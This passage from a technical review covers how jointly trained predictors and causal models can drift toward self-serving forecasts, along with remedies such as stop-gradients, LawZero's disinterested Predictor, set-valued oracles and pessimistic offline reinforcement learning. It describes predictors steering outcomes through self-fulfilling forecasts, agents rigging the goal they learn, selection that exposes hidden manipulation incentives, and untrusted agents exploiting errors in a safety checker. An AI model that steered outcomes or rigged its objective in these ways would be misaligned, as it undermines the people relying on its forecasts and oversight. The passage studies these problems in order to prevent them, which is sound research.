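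This is evidence against expecting joint training to fail everywhere, but it is less relevant to counterfactual losses because the classifier still trained the model to produce realistic transitions, and the agent kept collecting real ones. The dynamics were also deterministic, so in theory the best joint model was the true one, since reweighting by return changes nothing when each action has only one possible result. Any remaining optimism came from the networks' limited ability to represent the dynamics. In the petrol example, by contrast, a range of models fits the data perfectly.

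### Deliberate optimism and real exploration

Control theorists have long had a reason to prefer optimistic models, an idea that *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces to work by Kumar and Becker in 1982. An agent that always acts on its best-fitting model can get stuck with one that is accurate about the actions it takes but underestimates the alternatives. Similarly, if a diner tries two restaurants, has an unlucky meal at the better one and never goes back, no new experience corrects the low estimate. If the estimate were too high, the diner would return and discover the error.

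Kumar and Becker's remedy chooses the model that maximizes

α(t) × (best achievable reward in the model) + (average log-likelihood of the data).

The weight α(t) shrinks to zero as the number of observations t grows, but tα(t) grows without limit. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) explains that the likelihood therefore eventually dominates. In the formula for the delivery records, this corresponds to λ growing more slowly than n, so that the shift in s disappears.

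In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) applied this method to large world models. They added a term to the training loss of DreamerV3, a leading model-based system. The term makes simulated transitions more likely if they lead to better-than-expected rewards. The average score on 26 Atari games rose from 97% to 153% of the human level. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 percentage points, so the average overstates how widely the method helped.

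Mete and colleagues gave the optimistic bias a weight of 0.0001 and report that a weight of 0.1 drastically lowered performance. This suggests that even when real exploration can correct the world model, the bias must be small to avoid hurting performance.

The direction of the bias should depend on whether such correction is available. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward model to human comparisons of a language model's answers, and adds a term for the highest value any policy could achieve under that reward model. The term favours reward models with a high achievable value when new comparisons keep arriving, but its sign is reversed to penalize them when the dataset is fixed.

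Joint training on a counterfactual loss biases the causal model towards optimism, since it favours models in which the predictor can achieve a low loss. But the agency can't act on its optimism about s and then see worse results than it expected, because no further announcement tests s.

### Models that train on real returns

Joint training is not harmful in itself. The game-playing system MuZero learns its world model, policy and value estimates together (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes that a single summed loss trains all the components. The model only has to predict rewards, values and the moves that the search will favor, and doesn't have to reproduce the board or screen.

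MuZero differs in what its model has to match. Its reward prediction must match the reward the agent actually received. In chess, shogi and Go, its value prediction must match the actual result of the game, so predicting a win lowers the loss only if the player goes on to win. In Atari games, the value target is only partly real, because it combines several real rewards with the search's own estimate of everything after them.

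Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the trained Go system with searches of up to 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. The longer searches had many more chances to exploit errors in the model, but the system still played as well as one that searched using the exact rules of the game. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go.

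A designer can therefore assess a joint method by checking whether the loss that reaches the model contains a real outcome or only one the model generated. In the petrol example, the loss compares the forecast with a shortage simulated by the same model that training is adjusting. Adding real records helps only with the parameters those records depend on. Actual shortages constrain the total effect of an announcement, and weeks without an announcement constrain m. Neither constrains s, but records of deliveries can.

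### Rigging a learned standard

Something similar can happen when an agent learns what its goal is while pursuing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to follow. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if the answer is "banker", and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if the answer is "doctor". If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal worth more by asking the mother.

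Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected result of the learning. They show that this can lead an agent to accept a sure loss. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either goal, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. In one of their grid-world experiments, both parents would say "doctor", so the agent avoided asking either of them, which left its goal officially undecided, and collected the banker's money. The agent calculated that this was worth 4.9, but it was worth −0.1 under the correct goal.

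Joint training similarly shifts the standard of evaluation towards a world in which it is easier to score well. But Armstrong and colleagues' agent has to act to influence what it learns, whereas gradient descent changes s directly, so nothing observable has to happen in the town.

They also define a stricter property, calling a process uninfluenceable if the learned goal depends only on facts about the environment. To show why this matters, they describe a chess player whose goal, to win as white or as black, depends on a coin flip. The player can reverse the goal but not the colour it plays. Reversing the goal leaves the probability of each goal at one half, so the process is not riggable, but the player ends up trying to lose, which is much easier.

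The same kind of distortion can leave the average forecast unchanged. Suppose half of the towns have a 60% chance of a shortage and half have a 40% chance. Joint training with λ = n moves the model's figures to about 68% and 32%. The average is still 50%, so comparing overall rates would not reveal that every town's forecast is off by about eight points.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy in which the agent pursues the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy, so its own behaviour can't affect that goal. They describe Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which inspired the erasure episodes, as a version of this idea. But they assume that the agent knows the causal graph and the relevant probabilities. If training can adjust those too, the counterfactual goal becomes open to influence again.

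### The closest existing experiments

No known experiment uses a path-specific loss to train both a predictor and the causal model used to evaluate it. The argument that joint training can push the model to misroute influence therefore rests on the derivation above and on analogies with reinforcement learning.

*A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) jointly trains one network to predict a causal graph and to answer observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. Each training example includes the correct counterfactual outcome, so the network can't lower its loss by substituting a more convenient one. This shows that joint training can work when the correct counterfactual outcomes are known, but a real-world forecaster doesn't have them.

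Research on fairness comes closer. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) fit a statistical model to data while keeping the effect of a sensitive trait along forbidden paths within set limits. The fitted model is meant to describe a fairer world than the one that produced the data. Depending on how they estimate the effect, the constraint can alter the model of the outcome, the models of the variables along the paths, or both.

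In one experiment, Nabi and Shpitser predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, and treated any direct effect of race as forbidden. In the unconstrained model, that effect multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Forcing the multiplier to lie between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered prediction accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Fitting a model can therefore nearly eliminate a path-specific effect with little loss of accuracy. Nabi and Shpitser impose this constraint explicitly and within stated limits, whereas a joint counterfactual loss would alter such effects as a by-product.

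When more of the model is free to adjust, the change worsens its fit even less. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, prove that if the constraint may alter a larger part of the fitted distribution, the result can be at least as close to the observed data. They consider this an advantage because it improves prediction. It would be a drawback for the petrol agency, because a model that can adjust both the companies' and the drivers' reactions can misroute the whole effect without fitting the records any worse.

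Nabi and Shpitser object to other researchers' proposal to remove some paths from the causal graph whenever the data cannot determine the forbidden effect. They call this "redefining success", because conclusions drawn in a model that departs from the truth no longer apply to the real world.

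## Can training keep the loss from reaching the causal model?

Joint training distorts the causal model because the counterfactual loss can change the model's parameters. The designer can prevent this by fitting the causal model to data alone, freezing it, and then training the predictor on the loss that the frozen model computes. If both have to train at the same time, the designer can instead use a stop-gradient, an instruction in the training code to treat a quantity as a constant so that the loss cannot change the parameters that produced that quantity.

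In the petrol example, separation keeps the misrouted effect s at the value fitted to the delivery records. It also keeps the model's probability of a shortage without an announcement near 60% instead of letting it drift to 68%. But the fitted model can still be wrong, and if fitting left s at 0.2, the agency still announces 83% and the exploitation gap is still 0.111.

The designer can remove part of this gap with a further stop-gradient, which treats the simulated shortage probability q as a constant whenever training adjusts the announcement p. Training then moves p towards q as if q didn't depend on p, and stops when both are 75%. This removes the eight percentage points of error due to steering, but the 15 points that come from the model itself remain, and the exploitation gap is 0.075.

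In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson analyse this kind of stop-gradient in general. They prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, training can settle on exactly those forecasts that match the probability they bring about, called fixed points. For the newspaper, training would settle on 10% if it starts below 60% and on 90% if it starts above, but not on the dishonest 100%. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than rewarding the choice of outcome, but warn that a system might still optimize outcomes while finding a fixed point.

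### LawZero's disinterested predictor

The AI safety organization LawZero has built a design around keeping such rewards out of training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes its answers towards a Bayesian posterior, which starts from a prior over possible causal models of the world that favours shorter ones, and reweights each model by how well it explains a fixed dataset. The dataset separates facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people said, so a false claim counts only as evidence that someone made it.

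A posterior can leave some causal questions unresolved. Without data on deliveries, the posterior over s stays as spread out as the prior allows, no matter how many announcements and shortages the agency records.

The design treats a published forecast as an intervention, not as evidence about the past. The Predictor learns to answer questions such as how likely a shortage would be if the agency set its forecast to 80%. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this partly by building toy situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) concede in *The Scientist AI*, an earlier overview of the design, that answering such questions accurately remains an open problem.

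Training must also never reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. This ban covers the loss, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep. Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast consequences. To illustrate the steering that the ban is meant to prevent, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

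A path-specific loss that permits some influence would break this ban, because it scores an announcement partly by the announcement's predicted effects. LawZero's design is therefore an alternative to training on such a loss, not a safer way to do it.

### A symmetry test for consequences

Bengio and colleagues also express the ban as a mathematical property. Let σ be a shuffle of all possible worlds that can be undone and that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. It might swap heads and tails in every future coin toss, for example. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

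Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

A loss J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor after the same relabelling. A training process is consequence-invariant if relabelling the predictors before and after an update leaves the probability of that update unchanged. The posterior is consequence-invariant because relabelling changes neither the data nor the prior. A partly trained network usually isn't, because its errors are asymmetric, so Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariance only of the loss and the training process.

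The main example is a marker that moves left or right along a number line. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast of that step, provided the forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling, so a Predictor could steer the marker and still be perfectly accurate. Swapping left and right is a valid shuffle, so an invariant Predictor's forecast of a right step at position z must equal its forecast of a left step at −z. To steer towards +5, it would have to favour right steps at both 3 and −3, but it can't do this because favouring right steps at 3 means favouring left steps at −3.

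Steering towards 0 satisfies the symmetry, so the definition allows it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they have not analysed.

The left–right symmetry also does not rule out a preference for predictable outcomes. Under squared loss, a self-fulfilling forecast q has an expected loss of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 1/2 and 0.1875 at both 1/4 and 3/4. A loss on real outcomes therefore rewards steering the marker firmly in either direction equally, so swapping left and right leaves the loss unchanged. Other shuffles may rule out such a loss, and the explicit ban already does.

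### The split objective

Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build a loss that obeys the ban:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Dₙ is the fixed dataset and sg is the stop-gradient. Q_past contains the Predictor's beliefs about the data, their causes and the mechanisms that explain them. Q_future contains its predictions about later events, including the effects of its own published forecasts. The first term fits the explanations to the data, and the second derives predictions from those explanations. In the petrol example, the first term would estimate how drivers and fuel companies respond to announcements, and the second would use those estimates to predict next week's shortage. The stop-gradient would prevent an error in the second term from changing the estimates.

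This relies on future events following the same mechanisms as past ones. Bengio and colleagues call the split sufficient for the explicit ban, but say they have not yet analysed whether it satisfies the formal symmetry requirement. They also say the symmetry requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour and its exact relationship to the ban needs more work.

Under the safety theorem, the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in ten million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 100,000. Nobody can currently compute either number.

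The argument that R is tiny assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a harmful chatbot might get past the Predictor only if the Predictor misjudges 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in a causal model can be far from independent, since a single wrong value of s shifts the announcement in every town in the same direction. The theorem also measures safety against the posterior rather than reality and leaves out harm from mistakes caused by too little data, so it gives no protection against a frozen model that is wrong for that reason.

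### Searching for a forecast that stays correct

When a forecast affects its own outcome, someone still has to decide which number to publish. In LawZero's design, this is the job of the Scaffold, the code around the Predictor. It looks for a number q such that

q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q)),

which means the Predictor would still give the same probability after taking the effect of publication into account.

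This calculation keeps every causal path. For the petrol agency it becomes p = 0.6 + 0.3p, so the agency announces 86%, and shortages follow about 86% of the time. The split between drivers and fuel companies no longer matters, and real outcomes can reveal a mistake about their combined effect. But the forecast still alarms drivers and makes a shortage much more likely than silence would.

The search runs through a learned model, so small errors in the model can greatly change the result. Suppose the Predictor underestimates the probability of a bank run by three percentage points after every possible forecast. The fixed points at 60% and 90% then disappear from the model, and the only self-consistent forecast left is about 6%. Publishing that forecast leads to a run about 9% of the time. With an accurate model, the Scaffold could also have chosen 60% or 90%.

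If no self-consistent forecast exists, the Scaffold can publish the one with the smallest mismatch. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example where this can go badly. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast up to 70% therefore leads to a 90% risk, and any higher one to a 20% risk. Hudson notes that a predictor optimized for accuracy would report exactly 70%, so these patients would not get the extra care. A search for the smallest mismatch picks the same number, even with a perfect model.

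The Scaffold also uses the same Predictor to check for harm. It compares the probability of a harmful event if it releases the forecast with the probability if it releases nothing. It withholds the forecast if release would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and release would really raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, an increase of 0.70 in the log-odds. With an accurate Predictor, the Scaffold would withhold the forecast. If the Predictor instead put the risk after release at 1.5%, the computed increase would be 0.41 and the Scaffold would release the forecast.

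The check would not help the intensive care patients either if doctors give no extra care without a forecast. The patients' risk is then 90% whether the 70% forecast is released or withheld, so releasing it adds no harm.

The rules allow the Scaffold to prefer whichever self-consistent forecast has the lowest predicted harm, which also makes errors in the harm predictions exploitable. If three forecasts are equally harmful and the Predictor's errors about their harm are independent, with standard deviation σ, the chosen one is on average 0.85σ more harmful than predicted. The Scaffold may also use the Predictor to vet proposals from an untrusted AI agent. If it picked the safest-looking of 100 equally harmful proposals, the Predictor would on average have underestimated that proposal's harm by 2.5σ. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agentic systems to future work.

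### Heitzig's set-valued answer

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) wants to remove the choice among self-consistent forecasts, because a capable system could learn to use that choice to favour certain outcomes.

Heitzig also rejects the counterfactual alternative. If someone asks how likely an event is assuming they never learn the answer, reading the answer makes that assumption false, so the answer no longer describes the reader's situation. The petrol agency's 60% is correct for a town where nobody hears a forecast, but once drivers have heard it, the probability is 78%.

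This is a good reason not to publish a counterfactual probability as if it were an ordinary forecast, though a reader who knows that the 60% assumes no reaction can still use it. It is a weaker objection to training with a counterfactual loss, because the purpose of that loss is to remove the reward for steering.

In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced. Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C, and f(∅) the probability if it gives no answer. It would be natural to require only that f(C) lies in C. But the sets {10%} and {90%} both pass that test, and neither contains a smaller set that does, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. Heitzig instead requires

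C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Readers may narrow the reported set C to any part C′ and act on that. C must contain exactly the probabilities that can result when readers adopt such a part. Enlarging C can only add values to the right-hand side of the equation, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a smallest set satisfying the equation exists. The oracle reports that set.

When the oracle must report an interval, its answer is simple under three conditions. A higher announced probability must never make the event less likely, small changes in the announcement must have small effects, and announcing a range must never produce a probability outside those that its individual values would produce. The interval runs from the event's probability when the oracle gives no answer to the fixed point reached by announcing that probability, then announcing the probability that results, and so on. For petrol, the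 sequence is 60%, 78%, 83%, 85% and so on towards 86%, so the oracle reports "60% to 86%".

The result can depend heavily on the starting point. Heitzig works through a version of the startup example in which the startup has a 40% chance of success if the predictor gives no answer, and hearing a wide range unsettles the founder. The smallest set covers 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%, and leaves out 80% and 90%. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling number gives 10% to 90%, which is fairer to the optimistic outcomes but gives very little information. The designer has to choose between the two rules in advance.

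Heitzig offers the method as a selection rule for LawZero's Scaffold, on the condition that no gradient flows back through the choice of fixed point. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested a similar rule, which picks the least committal prediction about the future. In the intensive care example, Heitzig's interval would run from 20% to 90%, which at least leaves the problem visible.

But the rule still depends on a learned estimate of how people would react. If the model estimates the total effect of a petrol announcement as 0.2p instead of 0.3p, the interval becomes 60% to 75%. If drivers respond to its midpoint, the actual probability of a shortage is 80%, outside the interval. Heitzig lists estimating these reactions as an open problem, since an outcome only follows the report the oracle actually made.

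### Shared weights and repeated retraining

A stop-gradient blocks only one route from the loss to the causal model. In the split objective, Q_past and Q_future are both answers from the same Predictor. If one neural network produces them, the loss on future predictions still changes the network's weights, and some of those weights also determine its beliefs about the past. To first order, a training step of size η on the future term changes a past belief by

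−η (∂Q_past/∂θ · ∂Q_future/∂θ) ∂J_future/∂Q_future,

where θ stands for the shared weights. The change is zero if the two answers depend on different weights, but generally not otherwise.

This leak should change s less systematically than joint training does. With a stop-gradient on s, the gradient of the petrol loss flows only through the announcement, and s changes as a side effect, in a direction that depends on the network. Using separate networks prevents the leak, as does freezing the causal model before the second stage of training.

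Retraining can distort the causal model even when no loss on future events reaches it. Each of LawZero's training runs uses a fixed dataset, but Bengio and colleagues allow a later run's dataset to include the observed consequences of earlier forecasts. Suppose the petrol agency announces a 60% chance of shortages, shortages occur 78% of the time, and the agency fits its next model to those outcomes without recording the announcement. The new model will estimate that shortages would occur 78% of the time without an announcement. If the agency then announces 78%, shortages rise to 83%, and after several more rounds the estimate approaches 86%. Recording each announcement as an intervention prevents this error, provided the announcements vary enough to reveal their effect.

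### Selection without gradients

A developer can also distort the causal model by choosing which version to keep. Suppose a developer trains 20 copies of the petrol model and fits s separately in each, using small samples of deliveries. The true value of s is 0, and the fitted values vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The copy with the lowest model-computed loss will have the largest s, which averages about 0.09. If the developer keeps that copy, the announced forecast is 68% instead of 60%, even though no gradient connected the loss to s. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow checkpoints (saved versions) to be selected only by measures based on the fixed dataset.

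*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed experimentally that selection can reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides. The experiments used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.

In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the randomness of the other at the next step, which lowers future loss. In another test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. The researchers trained the agent only on its current reward, so it should defect.

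Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Under population-based training, large populations often failed, and shorter intervals between replacements made failure more likely. Failures occurred even when the researchers replaced learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues think this is partly because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step earlier, and so scores well at selection.

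The failure also occurred without selection. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, with no population and no weight on future rewards. The researchers had chosen starting conditions that made this possible, and without those conditions the agent always learned to defect.

Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each learner's earlier actions goes to another learner. In both tests, it brought undesirable behaviour close to the level seen under ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations.

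Krueger and colleagues then ran 20 trials of the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later reused, each with 20 learners selected on accuracy. Selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At the same level of accuracy, selection increased this drift among learners that were over 60% accurate and reduced it among weaker ones. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in this experiment. They had built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment tests whether selection amplifies it, not how common it is in real recommenders.

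Treutlein and Hudson later applied the lesson to predictors. They pointed out that a search over training settings could bypass a stop-gradient if it selected settings by the total score earned during training, because it would favour algorithms that steer outcomes. Hudson added three other ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes without an intended gradient. The model may itself search for the prediction with the best expected score, it may generalize badly from historical data to situations it can influence, or its developers may train it without gradients.

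Hudson proposes making two or more predictors compete and reducing each one's score by the average score of the others. A more predictable outcome helps all of them equally, so none gains by causing it. In a toy environment, this kind of training prevented manipulation. It also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than taking away the incentive to manipulate did.

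Competition doesn't correct the model that computes the scores. If two forecasters competed inside the petrol model with s = 0.2, and the agency published their average, both would settle on 75%, still 15 points too high.

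## How do ensembles, uncertainty penalties and pessimism work in reinforcement learning?

Freezing a causal model stops training from making it worse, but the predictor can still rely on the errors the model already has. Reinforcement learning researchers have long faced the same problem with world models. The problem is most acute in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect new data to correct the model. Most of their solutions estimate where the model is unreliable and keep the policy from depending on it there.

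A small example helps to compare these methods. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which ends the episode. The recordings contain many instances of one action and hardly any of the other. Five models fitted to the recordings predict these rewards:

| Action | Five predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.14 | 5 |
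| Unfamiliar | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 3 |

An agent that trusts the mean picks the unfamiliar action and earns 3 instead of 5.

### Ensembles that vary the model during a rollout

An ensemble is a set of models fitted to the same data. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a planner called PETS around one. It works as follows:

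1. Fit five neural networks to the recorded transitions, each on its own random resample of the data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state.
2. Propose many action sequences from the current state.
3. Simulate each sequence 20 times, using a randomly chosen network for each simulation or, in another variant, for each step.
4. Average the rewards, concentrate the search around the best sequences and repeat.
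5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, record the result and plan again. Refit the networks after each trial.

The predicted variance represents randomness in the environment, which more data would not remove, while disagreement between the networks represents a lack of data. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times less experience than one leading method without a world model and 125 times less than another. In three of the four tasks, ensembles of networks that predict a variance did best. A single network without a predicted variance did worst.

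In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) used an ensemble to train a policy instead of planning each action. In their method, ME-TRPO, a randomly chosen network predicts each simulated step, so the policy can't depend on one network's mistakes for a whole rollout. After every five updates, the algorithm estimates the policy's return in each network separately. Training continues while the return improves in more than 70% of the networks. Otherwise, it soon stops so the algorithm can collect real data. Kurutach and colleagues report that ME-TRPO matched the best methods that don't use a world model, with about a hundredth of the data.

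Neither algorithm penalizes an action for disagreement among the networks. In the example, PETS would estimate an average reward of 8 for the unfamiliar action. ME-TRPO's test would also allow a switch to it, because four of the five models, or 80%, predict an improvement. Both algorithms would then try the action, receive a reward of 3 and refit their models, whereas an offline agent can't collect new data to correct its models.

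### Short rollouts from recorded states

Another remedy is to keep rollouts short, because errors build up along a rollout. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced MBPO, which starts each rollout from a state in the real data, simulates only a few steps, and trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated transitions. Even single-step rollouts helped considerably. The agent still learns about late stages of a task because some rollouts start from states recorded late in an episode.

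A short rollout doesn't show what happens after it ends, so MBPO also trains a value function, which estimates the return from each state and action onwards. The value function also has errors, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### A reward penalty for estimated model error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to offline learning by replacing the reward r(s, a) with

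r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for action a in state s, and λ is the penalty weight. If we use the standard deviation of the five predictions as u, the example gives:

| Penalty weight λ | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 8.00 | unfamiliar |
| 0.5 | 4.93 | 6.59 | unfamiliar |
| 1 | 4.86 | 5.17 | unfamiliar |
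| 1.5 | 4.79 | 3.76 | familiar |
| 2 | 4.72 | 2.34 | familiar |

The choice changes at λ = 1.12. The penalized value of the unfamiliar action falls below its true reward of 3 only at λ = 1.77, so a penalty can lead to the right choice before it has removed all of the overestimate. But if the unfamiliar action were really worth 8, any λ above 1.12 would lead to the wrong choice, and the agent would get 3 points less.

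The theory behind the penalty starts from an exact expression for the model's overestimate of a policy π:

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ Σₜ γᵗ E[G(sₜ, aₜ)].

The sum runs over the states and actions that π visits in the model. G(s, a) is the error caused by a single wrong transition. It equals the expected real value of the next state when the model generates it, minus the expected real value when the real environment generates it. If c·u(s, a) is always at least |G(s, a)|, then with λ = γc the penalties add up to at least the overestimate, so the penalized return η̃(π) is never higher than the real return.

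This also limits how much the agent can lose through caution. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalized return, and let ε(π) be the total discounted value of u along π's simulated rollouts. For any other policy π,

η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π).

The first step holds because η̃ is a lower bound, and the second because π̂ maximizes it. The last step holds because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λε(π), and the penalty subtracts another λε(π). The policy that produced the recordings should have a small ε, since the model is accurate for the behaviour they contain. The learned policy should therefore perform at least nearly as well as the policy that produced the recordings.

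The weight λ that guarantees this can be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the effective horizon is 100 steps and u is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next state, then λ is 99. An error of one percentage point would then subtract 0.99 from the reward for that step, which is almost the maximum reward.

In practice, nobody knows the true error, so Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted for the next state, and tuned λ by experiment. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. Unlike the disagreement used in the example, it also penalizes randomness that the model has learned accurately, such as the payouts of a slot machine with precisely known odds.

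### Ending the episode where the models disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gradual penalty with a cut-off. It fits four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions of the next state. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the simulation moves to a state called HALT, where the agent stays and receives a large negative reward. In the example, the largest distance is 0.4 for the familiar action and 8 for the unfamiliar one, so any threshold between these values rules out only the unfamiliar action.

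Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, whereas HALT ends the episode at the first risky step.

Kidambi and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy's return in this pessimistic simulation can exceed its real return, provided the model is accurate in the region where the algorithm relies on it. The limit depends heavily on the horizon. With rewards between −1 and 1 and an effective horizon of 100 steps, a model error of 1% in that region allows an overestimate of 198, almost the whole range of possible returns (−100 to 100). In their experiments, the simulated return never substantially exceeded the real one.

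The MOReL paper also proves that some loss is unavoidable when the best policy needs states and actions missing from the recordings, because no offline algorithm can be sure of finding that policy. In the worst case, MOReL's loss is close to the smallest possible.

### Pessimistic values and adversarial models

*COMBO* (2021) makes the value function pessimistic instead of estimating uncertainty, because uncertainty estimates can be unreliable for deep networks. An extra term in the training loss lowers the estimated values of simulated states and actions that fall outside the recordings, and raises the values of recorded ones. In the example, this would lower the unfamiliar action's estimate from 8. The weight of the extra term plays the same role as λ.

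RAMBO makes the model itself pessimistic. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a game in which the policy is trained to raise its simulated return and the model is trained to lower that return while still fitting the recordings. Joint training on a counterfactual loss does roughly the reverse, because it changes the model in ways that lower the predictor's loss.

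RAMBO approximates the strictest form of pessimism, which chooses the policy that does best under the worst plausible model:

max over policies π of (min over plausible models m of η(π, m)).

If the five models in the example are the plausible ones, the worst predictions are 4.8 for the familiar action and 4 for the unfamiliar one, so the agent chooses the familiar action. This requires no penalty weight, but the designer still has to decide which models count as plausible.

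### Benchmark results

Most comparisons use D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots. The main test has 12 datasets, covering three robots (a half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker) and four kinds of behaviour, from random movement to a mixture that includes expert performance. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert performance.

The most direct evidence that the penalty helps is Yu and colleagues' comparison of MOPO with MBPO, which has no penalty. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets and averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO. In a harder test, they took recordings of the half-cheetah running and changed the reward to include jumping as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MBPO scored 2,971 and MOPO 4,017, so the penalty did not limit the agent to imitating its data.

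Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with the same kind of training without safeguards. Without them, the agent did well at first, often matching earlier offline methods, but its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. MOReL's real performance rose almost steadily.

Comparisons between the methods are less informative because researchers used different versions of the datasets. For the newer version, MOReL's scores come from Kidambi and colleagues, and the other methods' scores come from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025).

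| Method | Average, original datasets | Average, newer datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MBPO (no penalty) | 23.5 | – |
| MOPO | 36.7 | 70.3 |
| MOReL | – | 64.4 |
| COMBO | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | – | 68.9 |

COMBO is far ahead of MOPO on the original datasets and slightly behind it on the newer ones.

Tuning also affects performance. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept MOPO's basic design but searched for the best uncertainty measure, penalty weight, rollout length and number of networks for each of the original datasets. The average score rose from 34.2 in their own run of MOPO to 65.2. The best penalty weights ranged from 0.21 to 39, partly because the uncertainty measures have different scales.

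Ni and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose such settings by testing policies in the true environment. Benchmark scores therefore benefit from real feedback, even when the recordings are the only training data.

### How well disagreement tracks the model's actual error

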